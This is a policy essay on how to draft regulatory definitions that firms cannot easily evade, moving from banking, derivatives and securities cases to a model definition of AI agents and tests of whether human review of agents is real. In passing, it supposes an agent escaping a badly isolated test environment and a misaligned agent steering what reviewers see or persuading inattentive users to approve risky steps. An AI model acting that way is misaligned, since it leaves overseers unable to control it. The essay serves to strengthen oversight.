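In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to fix the definition by regulation. It extended "demand deposit" to any deposit that is payable on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered NOW accounts, and "commercial loan" to almost any credit that was not for personal use, including a bank's purchase of other companies' short-term debt. Two large bank groups told GAO that the wider meaning of "commercial loan" was a major reason they chose to keep commercial lending and drop demand deposits. When a definition requires two features, broadening one leads firms to avoid the other, so a repair has to cover both at once.

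In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down both of the Federal Reserve's changes without dissent. It held that a "legal right" to withdraw cannot mean a mere practice of allowing withdrawals. It also held that bankers use "commercial loan" to mean a direct loan to a business customer, and that the Federal Reserve had itself read the term that way throughout the 1970s. The Court accepted that NOW accounts generally served the same purpose as checking accounts and that there was much to be said for regulating the equivalents of banks, but it left that job to Congress.

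Congress closed the nonbank bank loophole in 1987, mainly by adding the word "or" to the definition of a bank. Since then any institution with federal deposit insurance has been a bank, whatever else it does. The change worked partly because Congress chose deposit insurance as a test. Firms had bought nonbank banks largely to get insured deposits, so they could now escape the definition only by giving up those deposits. Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them, under restrictions.

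The exemption for industrial loan companies, which began as small lenders to factory workers, has mattered more. In 1987 the industry held $4.2 billion in assets, and its largest company held $420 million. Insured lenders from a handful of states qualify if they have no more than $100 million in assets or take no demand deposits. The second condition brings back the distinction that failed before, because a lender that takes no demand deposits can still offer NOW accounts to consumers, as Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) explains. The law firm counts four conditional approvals between January and June 2026, for Ford, General Motors, Stellantis and the investment firm Edward Jones.

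These owners are still supervised. The FDIC's January 2026 order on Ford's bank, *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance*, notes that Ford and its finance arm are outside consolidated federal bank supervision. It therefore requires $1.5 billion in starting capital, a board with an independent majority, and agreements under which the parent companies submit reports, accept examinations and support the bank financially. Owners of industrial loan companies still avoid the limits on combining a bank with other businesses. Congress chose this exemption openly, so companies that use it aren't cheating. But the size of today's applicants shows that an exemption granted because an industry is small can end up benefiting very large companies.

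### Swaps that became futures

A firm can also keep its product almost unchanged and move it into a category with a different name. Energy traders did this in October 2012, when they moved from swaps to futures. An energy swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments as the price of a fuel such as natural gas changes. A future is a standardised contract, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The two can be nearly interchangeable when the swap is also standardised and goes through a clearing house, which stands between the parties and covers the loss if one of them defaults.

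The legal difference between swaps and futures became large after the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms that deal in more than a small volume of swaps to register as swap dealers, and futures do not count towards that volume. According to the CFTC's *Time-Limited No-Action Relief* (2012), a letter from staff of the US derivatives regulator, dealers had to start counting their swaps after 12 October 2012. The exchange operator ICE moved up its plan to turn its cleared energy swaps into futures and set the date for 15 October. Bayles, in a note for the law firm McDermott, put the number of contracts at more than 760 and explained that traders could use similar products while avoiding costlier reporting and collateral rules and possible registration as dealers.

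The regulator's staff made the move easier by letting firms exclude cleared energy and farm-commodity swaps from the count until the end of the year, along with swaps they were about to exchange for futures. The staff wanted to give traders time to decide whether and how to switch.

The case is useful to a drafter because the definition of "swap dealer" was already functional. The CFTC and SEC's *Further Definition of "Swap Dealer," "Security-Based Swap Dealer," "Major Swap Participant"* (2012) lists four activities, such as making a market in swaps or regularly entering into them as a business, and any one of them is enough. When the two agencies proposed the rule, they warned against reading the definition in an "overly technical or rigid manner". But all four activities involve swaps, and the conversion worked because the products no longer counted as swaps. A test of what a firm does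 is limited by how the product or system involved is defined, so a broad definition of an "operator of AI agents" would be of little use with a narrow definition of "AI agent".

A serious objection to calling this an escape is that futures were also regulated. Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, said in *Chairman Gary Gensler's Opening Remarks at CFTC Roundtable* (2013) that some realignment was "the natural order of things", because both markets now had comprehensive oversight and central clearing. Firms also remained under the swap rules, with 71 dealers provisionally registered by the week of the roundtable. Bart Chilton, another commissioner, said in *Futurization and Swapification* (2013) that some very standardised swaps should probably always have been futures.

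Chilton nevertheless worried that the converted contracts would be under-regulated. Exchanges had been lowering the minimum size for block trades, which are large, privately negotiated deals, in some energy futures. Traders could then keep trading much as they had in the swap market. In a comment letter to the CFTC, Barnard (2013) quoted the exchange group CME, which advertised a new future as having "the same economic exposure as an interest rate swap", and concluded more bluntly that regulatory arbitrage was driving the change.

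The objection is partly right. The harm from relabelling depends on which duties the product escapes and which new ones apply to it. The relabelled energy contracts were still centrally cleared and publicly priced, but they no longer pushed anyone towards registration as a swap dealer. Makers of AI agents would often take on fewer new duties by relabelling. If a company renames its purchasing agent "workflow automation" and so escapes an agent law, general consumer and data-protection law still applies, but no other set of agent rules does.

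### A functional test that has lasted

In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a Florida company was selling land or securities. Howey sold narrow strips of orange grove, mostly to people from other states who knew nothing about growing fruit. It also offered them a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the crop and paid the owners a share of the profits. Formally, these were sales of land with an optional service contract. The Court held that together they were an "investment contract", which the statute lists as a type of security, so Howey should have registered the offer.

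The *Howey* test has four elements. There must be

1. an investment of money
2. in a common enterprise
3. with an expectation of profit
4. that comes from the efforts of others.

The original opinion said "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts relaxed that word.

*Howey* is also a conjunctive definition because all four elements are necessary, so in form it has the same defect as the 1970 definition of a bank. It has held up much better because each element describes the bargain from the investor's side. A promoter who removes the expectation of profit has nothing left to sell to investors, but a bank that reserves a right to ask for notice loses no customers, because nobody expects it to use the right. Drafters should avoid requiring any feature that a firm can drop without its customers caring, which is more exact than the common advice to avoid lists joined by "and".

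Relabelling fails because a court looks at what the seller offered and what buyers were led to expect. This can also help the seller, as in *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), where the Supreme Court held that shares of "stock" in a New York housing cooperative were not securities because people bought them to get a flat to live in.

The most disputed element today is "the efforts of others." Issuers of crypto tokens argue that once a network runs without a central team, buyers no longer depend on anyone's efforts. If that is true of a given network, much of the reason for requiring disclosure disappears, because no promoter knows more than the buyers. Otherwise, a court can disregard the claim.

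Functional wording can leave it uncertain whether a rule applies. Eighty years on, federal appeals courts still disagree about what makes an enterprise "common". The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the crypto company Ripple in December 2020. In July 2023 a judge held that Ripple's direct sales of its token to institutions were investment contracts but its sales on exchanges were not. The two sides ended their appeals only in August 2025. Unlike large companies, start-ups usually can't afford nearly five years of litigation over whether a rule applies to them.

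In March 2026 the SEC tried to reduce the uncertainty with an interpretation that the CFTC joined. It replaced a 2019 SEC staff framework, according to Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026), and the SEC may revise it after public comment. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* reports that it binds both agencies and names 18 major cryptocurrencies as examples of digital commodities, which are not securities in themselves. Someone can still sell such a token through an investment contract, as Howey did with orange groves. The interpretation also covers how a token can become subject to an investment contract and how it can stop being subject to one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Interpretation Applying Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* (2026) explains.

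The *Howey* test is unchanged. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Clarifies Status of Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws* stresses that it remains binding precedent, which an agency cannot replace. Another law firm, Davis Polk, finds that "critical uncertainties persist", especially about when and for how long a token is subject to an investment contract.

Congress has tried to settle the matter by statute, and the dispute there is again about loopholes. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, stalled on 15 September 2026 when a Senate motion to move towards debating it failed 49–50. EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis accused Democrats of opposing efforts to deal with contract loopholes for crypto issuers. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that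 Lummis also says the bill closes a token loophole that Democrats themselves had raised. The bill lapses if it does not pass by early January 2027, and *Howey* governs until some bill passes.

Over the test's long life, promoters have not managed to make it ineffective by renaming what they sell. That is a real achievement, but the test's survival is limited evidence of how well it works, since nobody knows how many schemes have stayed outside it simply because no one sued.

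### Who has the power to widen a definition

The courts could apply *Howey* to new schemes because Congress had left "investment contract" undefined. The Federal Reserve did not have that flexibility. In *Dimension*, the Supreme Court observed that Congress had "defined with specificity certain transactions that constitute banking" instead of referring to the functional equivalent of a bank. Precise wording therefore lets firms see how to avoid a rule and prevents the regulator from extending it to cover them.

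The Federal Reserve had two arguments for following them anyway. It first argued that the Act's plain purpose was to regulate institutions equivalent to banks. The Court replied that a statute's purpose has to be found first of all in its words. The Federal Reserve also relied on a clause that let it issue regulations to carry out the Act's purposes and "prevent evasions". In a footnote, the Court held that this clause let it police only "within the boundaries of the Act", not move those boundaries.

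That footnote matters to anyone who hopes a general anti-evasion clause will rescue a weak definition. Eight months earlier, a lower court had given the clause much more force. It held that the Federal Reserve should have used the clause to reject U.S. Trust's plan for Florida, because reading "bank" literally would "destroy the important federal policy" of letting states keep out-of-state banks away, according to a Justice Department brief. Days after *Dimension*, the Supreme Court sent that case back for reconsideration.

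The SEC met a similar obstacle in 2024. American securities law has long distinguished dealers, who must register, from traders, who buy and sell for their own account but not as part of a regular business. Some fast-trading firms that were not registered as dealers had come to do much of what dealers do, particularly in the market for US government debt. In February the SEC adopted a functional rule that counted a firm as a dealer if its regular pattern of trading had the effect of providing liquidity to others, which means making it easier for them to buy and sell. In November a federal court in Texas vacated the rule, finding that it exceeded the SEC's authority and nearly eliminated the distinction between dealers and traders. The SEC later dropped its appeal.

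A single trial judge's opinion carries far less weight than *Dimension*, but the judge's decision to vacate the rule ended it nationwide. As policy, the SEC's reading was reasonable. The agencies' 2012 rule on swap dealers had used much the same reasoning, treating firms as dealers if they functioned to accommodate other people's demand for swaps. The important difference is that Congress had told the agencies in Dodd-Frank to further define "swap dealer". The two rules also differed in their subject and in who opposed them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

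American agencies now have even less room to interpret unclear statutes. The Federal Reserve lost in *Dimension* even though the Court applied a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of such a statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), though it recognised that Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. European courts give more weight to a law's objective, as the Court of Justice did in its ruling on mutated crops. A drafter in the United States should be much slower to count on courts to do the same.

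Dodd-Frank contains a better model than the general clause in *Dimension*. It requires the CFTC to further define "swap dealer" and related terms to include "transactions and entities that have been structured to evade" the law. Congress therefore names the definitions and expressly authorizes the CFTC to extend them. Such a power helps only if the regulator wants to use it, however. It did not stop the conversion of swaps into futures, which the CFTC's chairman regarded as a natural adjustment.

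### The hybrid form

A definition can combine the strengths of these examples in three parts: a list of cases that are certainly covered, a functional test for everything else, and an express power to change the list. The American definition of a security has the first two. It names stocks, bonds and many other instruments, and the term "investment contract" covers much of what the list leaves out. Because the list includes ordinary company shares, most firms never have to argue about the *Howey* test.

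The list should cover the bulk of the market, so that most firms and inspectors can tell by reading it whether the definition applies. It works best when it names activities rather than numerical thresholds, because firms may arrange their business to fall just outside a threshold, as they have in lease accounting and payday lending. Any one item should be enough to meet the definition, just as any one of four activities makes a firm a swap dealer.

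A list of exclusions needs more caution. The SEC's list of 18 cryptocurrencies gives their holders useful certainty, and the SEC can still apply the *Howey* test to the way people sell them. The exemption for industrial loan companies has no such safeguard, because a lender that meets its conditions is not a bank however large it or its owner becomes. An exemption is safer if it depends on the reason for granting it. If legislators exempt an industry because it is small, they should include a size limit that applies to everyone who uses the exemption.

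The functional test covers products that the drafter has not thought of. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as limited to things similar to the items before them, so the text should state that the list does not narrow the test. The test should also depend on effects that a firm can know before launch, such as whether its software can spend a customer's money, rather than on qualities it cannot easily determine, such as whether the software is "sophisticated". Since honest firms will sometimes misjudge a functional test, a legislator could reserve fines for firms that ignore the list or still do not comply after the regulator has told them they are covered.

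The updating power needs a named term, a criterion and a procedure. Without a criterion, firms can't predict how the regulator will use the power, and a court may find that the legislature delegated too much authority. A regulator that can add to a list can usually shorten it too, and its position can change while the statute stays the same, as when the SEC replaced its staff's 2019 view of crypto-assets in 2026. The functional test should therefore be in the statute, where the regulator can explain it but not repeal it.

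No study has compared hybrid definitions with other kinds, and the case for them rests on a few American examples. Hybrid definitions are also longer and leave some firms unsure whether they are covered. For a duty that costs little and rarely matters, a plain formal definition may do less harm.

### One definition rewritten

The definition in China's Implementation Opinions, read strictly, is conjunctive: it requires perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. A binding law on human oversight that covered the same products could use this text instead:

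> A "covered agent" is software, under any name, that can do any of the following with the access available to it, where no person has fixed the particular action beforehand: (a) pay money, place an order or accept contract terms for someone; (b) send a message or file a document in someone's name; or (c) create, change or delete records or program code on which other people rely. Software is also a covered agent if it can choose and carry out any other action outside itself that could materially affect a person's money, legal rights, safety or access to a service. Items (a) to (c) do not limit the previous sentence. It makes no difference whether the software has a memory, learns, uses a particular kind of model or consists of several parts. The regulator may by rule add an action to items (a) to (c) if it finds that the action carries a risk comparable to those already listed, remove an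 action that no longer carries such a risk, or extend this definition to software that a firm has structured to fall outside it. Any such rule takes effect at least six months after publication.

The definition keeps only execution and a version of decision-making from the original five abilities. It drops perception and interaction because they add nothing once software can act on the outside world. Memory appears only in section 3, under which a lack of memory is no defence. A company that replaces its language model with a rule-based program is still covered if the program chooses which supplier to pay. The phrase "access available to it" includes access that nobody intended to give, such as a way out of a badly isolated test environment.

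The definition leaves out a bank's standing order for the rent, because the customer has fixed the payee, the amount and the date. It also leaves out a chatbot that only answers questions, unless its answers carry out an action, such as refusing someone a service. It probably covers some software that needs little supervision, such as a spam filter, which deletes messages people rely on, and an automated trading program, which places orders but already has its own regulator. Both may deserve an exemption, which should state its reason and cover only the cases where that reason applies. Duties can then be lighter or heavier depending on a deployment's permissions, so that a spam filter does not need the same oversight as an agent with access to the payroll.

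The weakest words in the draft are "no person has fixed the particular action beforehand". Without them, the definition would cover standing orders. But a company could have its agent put every proposed payment in a queue, pay an employee to click "approve" several hundred times an hour, and argue that a person had fixed each payment beforehand.

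## Defining autonomy so that a nominal human reviewer does not defeat it

If a law applies only to decisions that are "solely automated", or that a system makes "without human intervention", a company may be able to escape it by paying one employee to click "approve" all day. The product does the same work at nearly the same speed, so customers notice no difference. The autonomy element of a trigger, meaning the part that concerns how far a system acts without human decision, then depends on a feature the company can give up at little cost.

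Lawyers already point clients to this option. An article in National Law Review tells businesses that they can use automated tools without meeting California's definition of automated decision-making, and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities", if a human is sufficiently involved. This advice is proper, since someone who approves outputs without reviewing them would not meet California's conditions, and legislators often want a competent reviewer. The problem arises when a definition depends on whether a person is present but doesn't specify what that person must do.

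Four sets of rules handle this differently.

| Rule | What brings an activity in | What takes it out |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of algorithmic trading | An algorithm sets any parameter of an order | A human sets every parameter |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing | A human really decides, instead of adopting a score |
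| California's rules on automated decisions | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | A human understands the output, reviews it and can change the decision |
| California's rules on autonomous vehicles | A car can drive without human control or monitoring | The system only assists a driver who must supervise it |

### Any parameter the algorithm sets

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39) as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Firms that trade this way must test their algorithms and block orders that exceed set limits.

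ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that a firm can't escape the definition of algorithmic trading just by having a trader authorise each order, despite the words about human intervention. It expects some firms to argue otherwise, but the authorisation doesn't change the fact that an algorithm chose the price or the quantity. On ESMA's reading, trading falls outside the definition only if humans determine all the parameters.

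This carries over well to AI agents. A payment also has parameters: the payee, the amount, the date and whether to pay at all. If the agent picked the payee, an employee's later approval doesn't change that.

The definition excludes systems that a firm uses only to route orders to trading venues, to confirm orders, to process them without determining any parameter, or to handle trades after execution. ESMA reads the routing exclusion narrowly, so it does not cover a "smart" router that determines parameters other than the venue. Software that only informs a trader of an opportunity is also excluded, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. This last exclusion leaves some room for a nominal human reviewer. ESMA's premise is that an algorithm of this kind determines none of the order's parameters, but if the software displays "buy 5,000 shares at €12.40" and the trader types in exactly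 that every time, it is hard to see that the trader has determined them either.

ESMA's reading has two other weaknesses. First, the briefing is not binding, although *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Second, a court might ask what "limited or no human intervention" adds to the definition if approval never counts as intervention. ESMA can reply that the intervention has to concern the setting of parameters. That reply is defensible, but the Federal Reserve lost in *Dimension* even though its reading of "demand deposit" was also sensible. A new law should therefore state in its text that approval does not count as intervention.

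The reading is also very broad. ESMA itself remarks that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, so the definition no longer separates a risky minority from everyone else. MiFID II copes by adding a narrower class on top. Trading counts as high-frequency if it meets three conditions:

1. The firm uses infrastructure meant to minimise delay, such as placing its servers next to the exchange's.
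2. The system initiates, generates, routes or executes individual orders without human intervention.
3. The firm sends, on average, at least two messages per second for any single instrument on a trading venue, or at least four per second for all instruments on that venue.

Messages here are orders, quotes and cancellations. A firm in this class cannot use the authorisation exemption open to some firms that trade with their own money, and it must keep time-sequenced records of every order.

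The second condition's wording, "without human intervention", invites a firm to add a reviewer, but it does little harm here. At two messages per second, a person would have half a second for each, and adding even a nominal reviewer would slow the firm so much that it would have to give up the business. The wording is therefore tolerable when the trigger also requires a speed that no human can match. Few AI agents that approve loans or send invoices need to work that fast, so a firm can let their proposals wait in a queue until someone clicks to approve them.

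### When a score amounts to the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Read literally, "solely" is the weakest autonomy element considered here, because any human contribution would defeat it. EU data protection regulators warned in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement".

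The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that it only supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

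The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. The lender could say that its employee made the decision, and the agency could say that it made none. The applicant would then have no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender does not know how the agency calculates the score.

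This test addresses the case of the trader who copies every suggestion. It depends on how closely the outcome follows the software's output, which a lender can check in its own records. If staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score largely determines the outcome, whoever signs the letter. But the Court did not say what counts as "strongly", so a firm whose staff depart from the score in one case out of five cannot tell from the judgment whether the test covers it. A high rate of agreement can also mean that the score is good and that careful people keep reaching the same conclusion.

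The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance in July 2025 on human intervention in algorithmic decisions. According to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*, the guidance aims to help the people who design such intervention inside an organisation, and covers what makes it meaningful rather than a token gesture. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify when a contract justifies an automated decision, but kept the word "solely".

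The United Kingdom has changed its statute so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under the same law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a minister can make regulations stating which cases count as meaningful. This resembles the hybrid form described earlier, because the statute contains both a functional test and a named power to make it more precise. On 31 March 2026, the UK data regulator opened a consultation on draft guidance. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thinks the guidance is relevant to many deployments that rank, recommend, approve or refuse, although it is not specifically about agents.

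### What California requires of a reviewer

California took the opposite course from *SCHUFA* and spelled out the reviewer's part. Its privacy agency first proposed, in California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), to cover technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. That last phrase would have reached a score that a human used as a key factor, much as in the German case. After public comments, the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace". A business now substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. (New York City's hiring law also turns on how much weight the software's output carries.)

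Human involvement has its own definition, which a second article in National Law Review sets out. The reviewer must

1. know how to interpret and use the output,
2. review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A firm must meet every condition on the list to avoid coverage, so each added condition makes the law harder to escape. Adding conditions to the law's scope has the opposite effect, because a firm can then avoid coverage by failing to meet any one of them. Here, a firm remains covered if its reviewer has full authority but no training, or is an expert who cannot overrule the machine. According to the first article, the work will probably fall to fairly senior people for this reason, so avoiding coverage costs more than one junior salary.

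The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed the rule to focus on use "without any human involvement", simplify compliance and come closer to other jurisdictions. The agency may revisit the definition. It also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence as unnecessary, so a company does not escape the rule by replacing a language model with simpler software. Calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making. The agency reworded that condition to make clear that a business cannot escape its duties by configuring a spreadsheet to make the decisions.

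The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, which include giving notice before use, a way to opt out and access to an explanation. These duties apply only to "significant decisions", which Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists as those providing or denying lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. No enforcement action has yet shown how the agency will treat a reviewer whose role may be only nominal.

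Enforcement will probably depend on the requirement to "review and analyze". A firm can document a reviewer's knowledge and authority with training certificates and a job description, but California's definition doesn't say what evidence would prove that the reviewer analysed a particular file. Although it describes a real reviewer better than the other rules do, a firm with good paperwork and exhausted staff might still satisfy it.

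### Cars that needed a driver

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. State law defined autonomous technology as technology capable of driving a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber argued that its cars lacked that capability because an employee sat behind the wheel and had to watch the road at all times. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber moved them to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following March.

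A definition based on capability applies whether or not a human is watching, which makes it good protection against a nominal reviewer. But Uber's argument was stronger than it sounds, because a prototype that keeps making mistakes cannot drive safely without a monitor, and so on a literal reading the worst prototypes need no permit. The DMV fixed this in its testing rules, which since 2018 have described a test vehicle as one that performs the driving while a human continuously supervises it. A drafter who covers agents "capable of acting without human review" should expect the same argument from a developer whose agent is unreliable.

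The supervision Uber relied on also turned out to be weak. In March 2018 one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. People whose only task is to watch a machine that is nearly always right tend to lose attention.

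Tesla's argument has lasted longer. It relies on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering body, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive anywhere). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises constantly. From Level 3 upwards the system does the driving while it is engaged. California's autonomous-vehicle rules apply to Levels 3 to 5. In late 2020 Tesla told the DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" feature for city streets was Level 2 and therefore exempt. The DMV accepted this, then told the company in January 2022 that it was revisiting the question after videos showed the feature driving dangerously.

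The SAE standard makes such a claim hard to refute. It says that a feature's level expresses the manufacturer's design intention and that no set of tests can conclusively establish it. Two cars could behave identically on the same street and belong to different levels because only one maker tells the driver to pay attention.

The DMV did make progress on advertising. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's decision that the marketing was deceptive. Tesla then changed its marketing and avoided a suspension of its licence. The case did not change the Level 2 classification, but it suggests a useful clause for an agent law. A company that markets its product as working without supervision should not be able to argue to the regulator that supervision keeps the product outside the rules.

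### Levels of autonomy for agents

Several groups have proposed similar scales for AI agents. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that companies have asked UK regulators for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most influential scale, which ranks agents by what is left for the user to do. A user acting as an operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

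The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four UK regulators, cites this scale but presents a different one in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that is expressly not policy. The Forum's scale names the software's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues from 2023, which uses some of the same words.

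| Level | Feng and colleagues (the user's role) | DRCF (the software's role) | Morris and colleagues (the AI's role) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Tool |
| 2 | Collaborator | Assistant | Consultant |
| 3 | Consultant | Operator | Collaborator |
| 4 | Approver | Collaborator | Expert |
| 5 | Observer | Autonomous actor | Agent |

"Collaborator" appears at three different levels. A contract that permits "agents up to collaborator level" could allow an agent that shares a document with its user, or one that starts and coordinates long projects by itself and asks for approval only when the stakes are high.

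Firms could still game the levels even if the vocabulary were clearer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They describe how a developer could run one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, at any of the five levels. That is useful for designers, but it means that the level is one of the easiest things about an agent to change. Safin and Balta (2026) make the same point in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* when they discuss checkpoints, which are fixed pauses at which a person must approve. Adding a checkpoint moves that step towards the approver level, and removing it moves the step towards the observer level.

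*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to help firms sort their own internal agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. It cites the SAE scale as evidence that regulation can be based on levels. It can, but the Tesla dispute shows the problem with relying on the maker's own description to set the level. A team that would face more paperwork at level 5 has an incentive to add an approval screen and declare level 4. Feng and colleagues concede that the two agents carry similar risks if a user can let the level 4 agent proceed "with a simple approval".

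Their scale has another gap for legal purposes, because the "user" can be another AI. An agent would be at level 4 if a second agent approved its every action, even with no human involved. This makes sense for engineers who build systems out of many agents, but a statute that borrows the scale has to specify that the approver is a natural person.

A declared autonomy level can also become false after the sale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Many users had moved the same product from the approver level to something close to the observer level.

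Experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from that conclusion, and nearly all of this evidence concerns programming, where people can usually undo mistakes. Still, the evidence counts against any rule that rewards a firm for the number of approvals it collects.

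Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher, and the certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or setting changed. To check the claim, the body would run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent fell short of a chosen success rate, testers would add approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The amount of help it needed would indicate its level.

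This is far better than a self-declared label, but it measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. How long a model can work unaided is likewise a question of capability, as in the dispute over OpenAI's phrase "long-range autonomy". An oversight law needs a test of whether people in a particular company stop the agent from doing harm. A certifier could get closer to that by adding a run in which a script answers "yes" to every request for approval. If the agent causes as much damage with the firm's reviewers as with the script, the reviewers aren't reducing the damage.

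### Tests of real review

A regulator can check whether human review is real by looking at how long it takes, how often reviewers intervene, what they are allowed to stop, and whether they can still undo the harm when they intervene.

Time is the easiest to check. Suppose a lender's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person approves each one in 20 seconds. That comes to 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. One employee could just do it in a working day, with no time for anything else. If reading an application properly takes three minutes, the same 1,000 decisions need 50 hours, which means eight people working seven-hour days. An inspector who knows only the number of decisions and the hours on the staff rota can calculate the most time that anyone could have spent:

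average seconds per decision = reviewer hours × 3,600 ÷ number of decisions.

If the lender employs one reviewer for half a day (3.5 hours), the reviewer has 12.6 seconds for each loan file, which is too short for a careful reading whatever the lender's policy document says.

The average can also mislead in the other direction. A reviewer might pass 950 routine cases in five seconds each and spend five minutes on each of the 50 difficult ones. The total is slightly lower, at about 5.5 hours, but the oversight is probably much better. A minimum time for every decision would forbid this arrangement, and reviewers could meet the minimum by leaving a case open on screen without reading it. It is better to require logs that show how review times vary and why some cases were sent for closer review.

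It also matters who chooses which cases a human reviews. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from escalation, where the agent decides when it needs help. Escalation saves a great deal of effort, but it lets the agent choose what its supervisor sees. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential, and that a misaligned one could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky steps. For legal purposes, escalation should count as review only if someone also checks a random sample of the cases the agent did not escalate.

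The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that people tire of confirming step after step, so their approval does little for safety. But a firm can fairly object that a good system should produce a low override rate. If the agent is nearly always right, a reviewer who rejects many of its proposals makes things worse.

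The objection is correct as far as it goes, and simple arithmetic shows why the rate alone cannot settle the matter. Leaving aside overrides that are themselves mistakes,

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch.

Suppose the lender's staff override two decisions a day out of 1,000, a rate of 0.2%. The rate would be the same whether the agent made two mistakes a day and the staff caught both, or made 40 and the staff caught only two, leaving 38 people a day with a wrong decision.

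A low override rate can mean that the agent is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss its errors. To find out which, the firm, or preferably an outsider, can mix proposals known to be wrong in with the agent's and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. A lender might plant five errors a day for ten working days. If reviewers catch 45 of the 50, their detection rate is about 90% (with a sample this small, anywhere from 79% to 96% is plausible), and the low override rate is evidence that the agent makes few errors. If they catch only five, the human review is nominal.

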